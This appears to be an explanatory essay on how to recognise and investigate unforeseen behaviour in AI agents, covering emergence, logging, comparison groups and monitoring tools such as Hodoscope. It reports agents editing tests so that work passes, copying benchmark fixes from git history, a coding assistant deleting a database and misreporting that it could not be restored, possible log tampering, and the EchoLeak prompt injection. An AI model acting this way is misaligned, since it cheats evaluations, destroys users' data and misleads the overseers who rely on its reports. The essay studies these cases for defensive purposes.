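# Recognising unforeseen behaviour in AI systems and finding the conditions that produced it

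## What emergent behaviour is and why it cannot be forecast in detail

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody specified and nobody could have predicted from the system's parts. George Henry Lewes coined the term in 1877, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The physicist Philip Anderson made the idea widely known with his 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that large aggregates of particles have properties that studying a few particles would not suggest. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term now covers systems built around language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The parts of such a system include its code, the model's training and the instructions the model receives.

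An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, usually over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The operator is whoever runs the system and can observe, change or stop it. A bank that rents a model from a laboratory is an operator, although it did not train the model. A transcript is the ordered record of one agent's run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act.

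Suppose an operator asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes a failing test. The agent reads the code, tries two repairs, and then edits the test so that it accepts the faulty program. Nobody asked for this edit, and nothing in the harness's code instructed it. The transcript shows the edit, but the chain of thought may not give a reason for it. If the operator had written "change the tests if you must", the same edit would have followed the instructions, so whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends partly on what people specified beforehand.

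Some complexity scientists think this use of the word is too loose. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve it for cases in which a system reorganises so that a new, shorter description predicts what it will do. Their model case is fluid dynamics, where an engineer can predict a flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. They argue that very few of the surprises in language models meet this standard, and that "learning" or "compression" describes most of them well enough. Operators still need the looser sense, because an unforeseen action can do damage whether or not it meets a technical standard. But the stricter sense is also useful, because a short description such as "This agent edits tests after two failed repairs" might predict what an agent will do, while a list of the model's billions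 of internal numbers would not help.

### Outcomes that only a run can reveal

A system can surprise even people who know all its rules, and the philosopher Mark Bedau offered an explanation in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considered systems made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how the state of each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale fact about such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule over and over. Bedau contrasted this with "strong" emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not work through its parts. He found that notion "uncomfortably like magic", whereas in weak emergence the parts and their rule produce everything.

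His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. The entire rule is that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The R pentomino, a connected pattern of five living cells, throws off debris and moving patterns for a long time. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to get from the rule to that result is to go through the steps. The difficulty is provable for the game as a whole, because Conway showed that its patterns can form a universal computer. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down.

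Bedau did not write about language models, but his definition also applies to them. The external conditions of an open system include everything that enters from outside, and if the system involves chance, they also include every chance event. For an agent, these are web pages, tool errors, messages from other agents, and the random draws by which most systems pick each next token. Nobody has a list of these beforehand, which makes forecasting harder still. Even a full rehearsal produces only one of many possible runs, so testing before release can only sample them.

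Philosophers have disputed parts of this account. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records the objection that "underivable except by simulation" describes the limits of our knowledge rather than a feature of the system, though Bedau had explicitly denied this. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that the lack of a computational shortcut does not by itself guarantee unpredictability. The first objection matters little to an operator, because nobody has a shortcut, whether it is impossible or merely undiscovered. The second matters more because it leaves room for coarser predictions.

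### Where unforeseen behaviour comes from

Emergent behaviour can appear when developers make a model larger, chiefly by adding parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and computation, and the larger model turns out to do things that smaller versions could not. Three-digit addition is the standard example. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion.

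Training on a narrow task can also cause unforeseen behaviour outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained a model further to write insecure code, and it then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. Researchers may not be able to foresee such behaviour by inspecting the training data. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a badly behaved model generate sequences of numbers, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a second model on the remaining data could still make it misbehave.

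Other patterns arise from interactions between agents and their surroundings, so no single component contains them. Krakauer and colleagues list stigmergy, in which insects deposit chemical traces that prompt others to act, and the colony allocates its effort efficiently as a result. Another example is flocking, in which each bird avoids colliding with its neighbours, aligns with them and stays close to them, and the flock steers around obstacles. Groups of language-model agents form their own conventions in a similar way, and a shared folder can serve the same purpose as the chemical traces.

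The origin of a behaviour affects where an operator could have found it. Testing a model by itself can in principle reveal a new ability or a trait that has spread, but not a pattern that needs five agents and a shared folder. The same model may also behave differently after somebody changes the harness.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Most of the debate over whether emergence in language models is real has been about what happens as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models' scores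 rose at 68 billion. Berti and colleagues count 137 catalogued emergent abilities.

Experts can easily misread why a model lacks an ability. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed a different design. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, then beat chance without that redesign.

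Wei and colleagues noted that many of their tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, which could make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. On six tasks they checked the model's loss, a continuous measure that falls as the model gives more probability to the right text. They found that loss improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they judged all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks.

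A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, made the scoring problem the main explanation. Suppose the probability *p* that a model gets one token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a task needs *L* tokens and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the expected score is roughly *p*^*L*. This formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false but close enough to reproduce the published curves. When *L* is 10, the formula gives the following values.

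| Accuracy per step | Expected wrong steps out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls in a straight line as accuracy per step rises. The right-hand column barely changes at first, then rises steeply. Going from 50% to 70% per step adds less than three points to the final score, while going from 80% to 99% adds about eighty. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 60% per step, a model will score exactly zero on a 100-question test more than half the time, and will look wholly incapable.

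Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps became smooth curves when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers instead of scoring each answer all-or-nothing. With the strict scoring and more test questions, even the small models performed above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

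Operators can take only limited comfort from this argument, because many consequences are also all-or-nothing. A break-in that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so harm can appear suddenly even when skill has improved steadily. But anyone who scores the steps as well as the outcome can get advance notice.

Scoring does not explain every jump in performance either. Berti and colleagues point out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also report work from 2024 in which jumps on two common tests persisted under continuous measures. However, they describe a 2025 analysis of several thousand publicly ranked models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests.

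*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile such results, which I think is the most useful idea in the dispute.

Researchers trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. Near the size at which a jump appears, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. In one experiment, they reset the upper part of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 80 different ways and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions in the mix, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, and above 20%, all 80 scored around or above chance. The split remained under a continuous measure, so the scoring method did not create it. In the experiments with small networks trained from scratch, however, the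 share of successful runs rose gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped. A chart with one run per size can therefore show a jump or a gentle slope, depending on the random seeds.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when learning happens, using models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each, and copies saved throughout training. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, at a point that differed between starts. The jump came earlier on average in larger models, and some of the small ones never made it.

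Both studies used small or partly reset models because nobody can afford to train a leading model eighty times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly. The evidence so far suggests that scoring methods create many of the reported jumps, but that some jumps are real within a single training run. It also suggests that the odds of an ability appearing, measured across many runs, change more smoothly than performance in any one run. This smoother trend is of limited help to a developer who can pay for only one run.

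### Thresholds, feedback and interaction

In systems with thresholds, a small change can have a much larger effect than people tend to expect. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. If ten agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the agent with threshold 0 acts unprompted, which sets off the agent with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have acted. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first agent acts and nobody follows. The average threshold has moved from 4.5 to 4.6, so an observer who knew only the average would have had no reason to expect a different outcome.

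Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can, surprisingly, make a group more predictable, because it becomes less sensitive to such chance differences in its makeup. In the example, an agent that occasionally acts one step early would close the gap.

Feedback occurs when what a system does changes the conditions under which it acts next. Bedau describes a computer model, built by Norman Packard, in which simulated creatures search for resources and reproduce. The creatures use up resources and collide with one another, so the current mix of strategies helps determine which strategies do well next. An agent that writes notes to a file and later reads them is in a similar loop. If each pass round a loop enlarges a deviation by 5%, the deviation is about 11 times its original size after 50 passes. At 10% a pass, it is about 117 times. Feedback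 can also damp a deviation until it disappears, so the size of the initial deviation is a poor guide to the size of the outcome.

Two conditions interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Baherwani and colleagues found an example inside their models. Continuing the repeated sequence required two attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. One had to track the previous token and the other had to copy. Because both were necessary, the success can't be divided into a percentage for each. For the same reason, an operator who tests suspected causes one at a time may find that none of them has an effect.

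### What remains knowable in advance

The Game of Life also shows what can still be predicted. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that travels diagonally across the grid. In general, the only way to find out whether a particular random starting field will soon produce one is to run it. But Bedau points out that running many random fields and counting how many produce a glider yields a simple law: a random field quickly produces one with probability *k*, which can be estimated more precisely with more observations. Similarly, an operator may be able to estimate how many runs in a thousand will end in an edited test without being able to predict which ones. That rate may not hold under other conditions, so a new harness or a different mix of tasks calls for a new count.

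We can rule out some outcomes without running the system. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of dead cells will never produce a glider. Similarly, an agent isolated from the network cannot send an email, as long as the isolation has no gaps.

Researchers can also test which conditions govern a behaviour without being able to forecast events. Those working with Packard's model suspected that mutation rates settled where they balanced the need to keep good strategies against the need to find new ones. If so, wiping out everything the creatures had inherited should make new strategies more valuable and push mutation rates up. At step 333,333, the researchers scrambled all the genes for behaviour. The population became much worse at gathering resources, mutation rates rose, and both later returned to their earlier levels. The hypothesis passed this test, even though nobody had derived the population's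 path from its rules.

Early evidence suggests something similar holds for traits that spread from narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the spread is uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Researchers had already named the trait being forecast, so this method would not have helped the people who first encountered it.

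Behaviour that has no name yet can be recognised only by how it differs from other behaviour. Someone who has watched enough debris in the Game of Life will notice a glider without ever having heard of one. Similarly, an unfamiliar habit in one version of a model can stand out against a comparison group, which is a set of runs that differs in one known respect, such as runs of an earlier version on the same tasks. This comparison works only if someone saved the ordinary runs before there was any particular reason to look at them.

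## What to record and what to compare it with

Operators have to decide what to save before they know which behaviour they will want to explain. A list of possible causes helps, because different causes leave traces in different places. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides such a list, modelled on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error, through the conditions on the day, to the airline's decisions.

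Their framework has three kinds of cause. System factors are features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to the situation and include the task, the tools and the information that reaches the agent. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task.

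Ezell and colleagues sort cognitive errors by stage, and illustrate them with a coding agent adding payments to a website. The agent may overlook existing code and plan to build it again, which is an error of observation. It may fail to work out that a subscription needs repeated billing, which is an error of understanding. It makes an error of decision-making if it writes its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists, and an error of action execution if it leaves out the code that handles failed payments. The labels describe visible mistakes, and Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents think as people do.

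| Factor | Record that bears on it | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | | |
| Training data and feedback | Developer's notes on the data and feedback behind each model version | Did training teach or reward this behaviour? |
| Learning methods | Log of changes in training methods | Did the behaviour arrive with a new method? |
| System prompt | Full text, with its version | Did the standing instructions encourage it? |
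| Harness | Code version; inputs and outputs of each component | Did the harness drop, alter or let through something important? |
| **Contextual** | | |
| Task | User's request; limits on time, money and tokens | Was the task vague, impossible or in conflict with other instructions? |
| Tools | Versions, access rights, calls, errors, state before and after | Did a tool fail, or allow more than the task needed? |
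| Information | Web pages, files and messages exactly as the agent received them | Was something false, missing or malicious? |
| **Cognitive** | | |
| Observation | Complete model input; chain of thought | Did the agent take account of the relevant item? |
| Understanding | Chain of thought; later actions | Did it misread what the item meant for the task? |
| Decision-making | Chain of thought, including plans it dropped | Which alternatives did it consider? |
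| Action execution | Exact tool calls and results | Did it carry out its plan correctly? |

One incident can involve all three kinds. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The harness failed to filter the email, the inbox contained malicious text, and the model followed it. Public accounts don't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Its chain of thought might show which, although a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

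The log of changes needs to include small ones too. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery together. Anyone who had logged only the most important changes could not have found such an interaction.

### What one agent's transcript leaves out

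Ezell and colleagues built their framework around a single agent, and the transcript supplies most of the evidence for it. But several conditions that can change an agent's behaviour may never appear in its transcript, so the operator has to save them separately:

- The exact version of the model, the harness and every tool. A product name can stay the same while the provider replaces the model behind it.
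- The time of each action, without which nobody can tell which of two agents acted first. The transcripts available for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lacked these times, so staff at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had to estimate them.
- The state of shared storage and services. A file that an agent reads at noon may have different contents by the evening.
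- The other agents that were running, with identifiers that tie each message to its sender and recipient, and each helper agent to the agent that started it.
- The permissions that the agent held at each step. Reading a password file that somebody left open is different from breaking into it.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that most logging methods record individual calls with their inputs and outputs, while fewer record the links between agents, the reasoning or the permissions. If the reasoning wasn't recorded, software can only guess at it. Watson, one tool in the survey, reconstructs plausible reasoning from the model's inputs and outputs, which gives an investigator a hypothesis about the run but no new evidence.

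Even the agent's input can be hard to reassemble. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmark (the set of tasks), the harness and the model's provider each contribute part of the input during an evaluation. Without all the instructions, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent that edited a test was reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

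Text that seems like clutter can also matter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests. AgentHarm's error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later, and could not have done so from a log of the agent's actions alone.

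### An example with a missing version number

Suppose the operator of a code-repair agent phases in a new prompt over the same two weeks that the model's provider phases in a new version of the model. The transcripts include the prompt, but they identify the model only by a product name that both versions share. The agent edits tests in 20 of the 1,000 runs with the old prompt and in 50 of the 1,000 runs with the new one, so the operator blames the prompt.

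The table divides the same runs by model version. The third column gives the edits we would expect if only the prompt mattered, and the fourth gives those we would expect if only the model mattered.

| Conditions | Runs | Edits if the prompt is the cause | Edits if the model is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, old model | 800 | 16 (2%) | 8 (1%) |
| Old prompt, new model | 200 | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
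| New prompt, old model | 200 | 10 (5%) | 2 (1%) |
| New prompt, new model | 800 | 40 (5%) | 48 (6%) |

Both explanations give 20 edits under the old prompt and 50 under the new one, so the operator can't tell from the records which is right. But restoring the old prompt brings the rate back to 2% only if the prompt is the cause. If the model is the cause, restoring the old prompt has no effect, and the rate rises to 6% once the provider has moved every run to the new version.

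The operator could use the version number to tell the two explanations apart. Among the 200 runs that combined the new prompt with the old model, the operator would find about ten edits under one explanation and about two under the other. Those runs exist only because the prompt and the model changed at different times. If both had changed overnight on the same date, even complete version numbers would not have helped, which is a good reason to make changes one at a time.

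### Choosing comparison groups

The most obvious comparison group is the previous model on the same tasks in the same harness. If the behaviour is absent there, it probably came with the new model. But developers often adjust the harness when they release a model. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and at the same time added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, telling the model to keep its text short. A before-and-after comparison could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

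Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one. On one evaluation, a new instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Because the older model's scores also fell, the new model could not have been the whole explanation.

Running the same model on other tasks shows how far a behaviour extends. If an agent edits tests only when the task is impossible, the operator should look for the cause in the tasks first. If it also bypasses checks when filling in forms or booking travel, the cause is more likely something these runs share, such as the model or the system prompt.

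Running the same task in another harness helps to separate the model's effects from those of the software around it. Anthropic had a rough version of this comparison in the same episode. From early March, users complained that Claude's work had become worse, and the company eventually traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The third change was the instruction about length. Because each change affected different users on different dates, together they looked like one broad, erratic decline. But customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) were unaffected, which suggested that the models themselves were not the cause.

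That comparison was rough because direct customers may send different kinds of work. An operator should run identical tasks through both harnesses to get a clean comparison.

A comparison group can also differ in a way nobody has noticed. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the complaints at first, partly because of an internal experiment with message queues and partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. The record of a run should therefore include every experiment and optional setting that was active.

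Operators also need to repeat runs without changing anything. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that a failure may reflect a defect, chance in the model's sampling, a condition in the environment, or some interaction of these. Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, and the operator needs to know this before interpreting a difference between two groups.

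It is unclear how quickly a comparison group goes out of date. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by topic. Only 14 were mainly about whether results remain valid over time. The safest course is to save a new group whenever the model, harness or mix of tasks changes.

### How much to keep and for how long

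Keeping only a sample of transcripts saves money but tends to lose rare behaviour. If five runs in 10,000 contain something unforeseen and the operator keeps a random 1% of transcripts, there is a 95% chance that none of the five is kept. If the operator samples 10% of agents independently, it will have both sides of a conversation between two agents only 1% of the time, so it is better to keep or discard whole groups of interacting agents.

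A reasonable compromise is to save brief facts about every run (versions, times, task, tools used and outcome), keep all full transcripts for a limited period, and keep a random sample for much longer. The operator can also archive runs that look odd, but should label them, because a collection of odd runs cannot show what is ordinary. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important categories, such as conversations about mental health crises. This works well for choosing transcripts to read, provided somebody records the sampling rates.

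Dubois and colleagues also list removing incomplete runs as a usual step in preparing logs for analysis. Operators looking for unforeseen behaviour should remove them only from a copy of the logs, since a run may be incomplete because of something the agent did.

Storage is rarely the main cost. Huo and colleagues note that the transcript of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, 10,000 such transcripts take up around four gigabytes as plain text, which is cheap to store, though screenshots and copies of files need far more space. Reading the transcripts is more expensive, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that having leading models read million-token transcripts several times can cost too much. Operators can still keep the text if analysing it is too expensive for now.

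Developers often keep records for only a short time. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set a default period, extend it when an investigation needs it, and store records for longer where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

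In the Claude Code case, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the decision on 7 April, 34 days later. By then, an operator that kept records of its runs for only 30 days would have had none left from before the change.

Privacy is the strongest reason to keep less data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and login credentials, which makes it a target for thieves. But removing sensitive text can also remove evidence, because the instruction that misled an agent may be in somebody's private email. One solution is to encrypt the originals, let very few people open them, and do routine analysis on redacted copies. Kirgis and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for sharing logs with independent evaluators. Privacy law or a contract may forbid some operators from keeping the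 originals at all.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

An agent with access to a command line may be able to change the log of its own actions. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. An agent told to free up disk space might also delete the file by accident. The paper recommends that only the software running the agent should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should accept new entries but prevent changes to old ones. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds that software should write each entry when the event happens, because a summary assembled at the end will be missing if the run stops early.

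Operators can also make tampering detectable. For each log entry, software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the entry's text. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so anyone who changes entry 40 must recompute every later hash to keep the log consistent. The latest hash will then no longer match a copy stored elsewhere.

Hashes protect only what reaches the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system of this kind and explicitly does not guarantee that every event will be recorded. Hashes also cannot expose entries that were false from the start. For example, METR estimated that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had in some places run a different command from the one the transcript showed.

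A second record made outside the agent's software offers better protection. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging inside that software, which can capture reasoning and other context, from logging at its boundary with tools, networks or the operating system. Boundary logs capture what happened, but often not which agent did it or why. Few methods combine the two. An operator with both can look for commands that appear in only one record.

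### What to ask of a model's developer

An operator that rents a model can record its own prompts, harness and tools, and whatever the model returns, but not the training data, feedback or learning methods. It may also never receive the full chain of thought. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work accordingly. Developers build logging that captures actions and reasoning, deployers adapt it to their own use, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps the agents' records consistent with one another.

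Before signing a contract, the operator should ask the developer to:

- return an exact version identifier with every response, and give notice before changing the version;
- keep a dated log of changes to training, filters, system prompts and experiments on live traffic;
- preserve the full reasoning and internal logs for longer when the operator reports something odd;
- keep withdrawn versions in working order, so that investigators can run them again under controlled access.

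The last request is easy to forget. METR's investigators could not query the main model in the incident they studied, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The news site The Decoder reported that, shortly before that investigation began, METR had called for investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Few customers could negotiate that much access for themselves, but they could ask the developer to commit to giving it to an independent investigator.

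The operator should also keep its own copy of everything it can see, in a format that other software can read. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), evidence must be independent of any one model vendor for an outside auditor to be able to check it. If the developer has agreed to store nothing, the operator's copy is essential, and any reasoning the developer does not pass on is lost as soon as the run ends.

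## Searching for behaviour that nobody has named

Most monitoring of AI systems starts from a list of behaviours that people worry about. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, drew up one such list for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It covers loss of control, in which people can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does. The method comes from intelligence agencies, which used it in the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first write down indicators, the things they would expect to see if a threat were growing. They then look for indications, which are documented cases of them.

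The list has seven indicators. "Aligned" here means pursuing what developers and users intend.

| Indicator | Meaning | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent chain of thought; invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the user is |
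| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors; old behaviour returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what the operator allowed | Odd network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training | Meeting the stated objective by unintended methods |
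| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned during use | Unlogged model changes; slow shifts in truthfulness |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based the list on published incidents and research, four closed meetings with AI companies and outside experts, and two simulated crises. They pair it with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research. At level 3, several incidents in ordinary use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. An organisation with these levels can decide in advance who will do what at each one. Engineers can also use the list to decide what to record, since nobody will notice an unusual permission request if the software doesn't log permissions.

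Some of the labels go beyond what the evidence can show. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a case in which a coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and told its user, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. They classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The deletion and the fake records are facts, but "scheming" is a claim about why the assistant acted as it did, and the logs may not be enough to establish that.

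The larger problem is that a list covers only what its writers imagined. Suppose a coding agent is asked to repair a program, but instead finds the finished repair in the project's archive and copies it. A reviewer could classify this as goal misgeneralisation afterwards, but couldn't have worked out from that definition which commands to search for. A behaviour that fits none of the seven indicators also won't raise the warning level.

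Less specific signs help a little. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that people outside an AI company could look for. One of the most highly rated was over-thoroughness, in which an agent does far more than its task requires. Looking for it could expose behaviour nobody had specifically in mind. But Bollinger and colleagues say they could not validate their framework on real cases of loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one.

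### Asking a model to flag anything else

An obvious remedy is to add a category called "other". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this when it searched its own evaluations for cheating. Its rubric listed the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with "other" for the rest (NIST, 2025). Three language models read each transcript, and each reported any cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10. Staff counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

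On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST's search found that three solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3 model came from answers published online. Successful cheating accounted for 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults that programmers have already fixed. NIST presents both figures as lower bounds, which is sensible because a model will use the "other" category only for behaviour it identifies as wrong.

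*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of a model missing a suspicious action until it was told what to look for. Programmers usually keep their code in git, a system that stores past versions, and the command `git log` lists the changes. Some agents working on SWE-bench had used it to find the official repair and copy it. Zhong and colleagues showed one such command to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the known trick, the same model flagged the command immediately.

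This was one action and one judge, so we can't infer from it how often AI judges miss such things. The judge's first answer seemed reasonable, since honest programmers use `git log` every day. The command was suspicious because one model relied on it far more than others did on the same tasks, which no judge could have seen from a single transcript.

### How Hodoscope compares groups of runs

Zhong and colleagues propose unsupervised monitoring, or searching records for distinctive behaviour without a list of what counts as misbehaviour. Their tool, Hodoscope, needs at least two groups of transcripts, such as two models on the same tasks or one model on two kinds of task. It works in six steps.

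1. A language model summarises each action, meaning one tool call and its result. The first line covers what the agent did and the second its apparent purpose, in about ten words each. The prompt tells the model to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions. Two agents that look up a function in different programs should therefore get nearly the same summary.
2. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
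3. A standard method called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together. The software temporarily duplicates points from smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dictate the layout.
4. For each group, the software estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map. It puts a small smooth hill on every point, adds the hills together, and scales the result so that the total volume is one. This scaling makes it fair to compare a group of 7,000 actions with one of 26,000.
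5. At each point on the map, it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study.
6. A person looks at the areas where the difference is largest, opens some of the actions there, reads the original commands and decides whether anything is wrong.

The subtraction in step 5 follows this formula:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

Here *p* is a point on the map, *g* is the group under study, and f_g(p) is the estimated density of that group's actions at *p*. *K* is the number of groups, and *h* stands for each group other than *g* in turn. Σ adds up the densities of those other groups, and dividing by K − 1 gives their average. The result, Δ_g(p), is positive where group *g* does something more than the other groups do on average, and negative where it does it less.

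Suppose an operator compares a new model with two older ones. At one spot on the map, the new model has a density of 0.30, and the older ones have 0.05 and 0.01. The average of the older two is 0.03, so the difference is 0.27 and the spot is bright red. If all three models had a density of 0.30 there, the difference would be zero and the spot would have no colour, even if the actions were alarming.

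Hodoscope can also produce a list of actions for a reviewer to read. It starts with the action where the difference is largest, then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight based on the difference by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. This gives the reviewer a variety of distinctive actions rather than many similar ones.

A search for rare actions, though simpler, would have missed the clearest case that Zhong and colleagues found. Actions that exploited the git history made up 163 of one model's 940 actions, or 17%, so they were common for that model and stood out only in comparison with the other models.

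### What the tests found

That case came from Commit0, a benchmark whose maintainers remove code from a software library and have agents rewrite it. The old versions were still in the git history. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, a cluster of git commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. They looked at a few of these actions and saw the agent browse old versions, find the original code and copy it. They told the maintainers, who removed the history and scored the models again.

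| Model | Score before the fix | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
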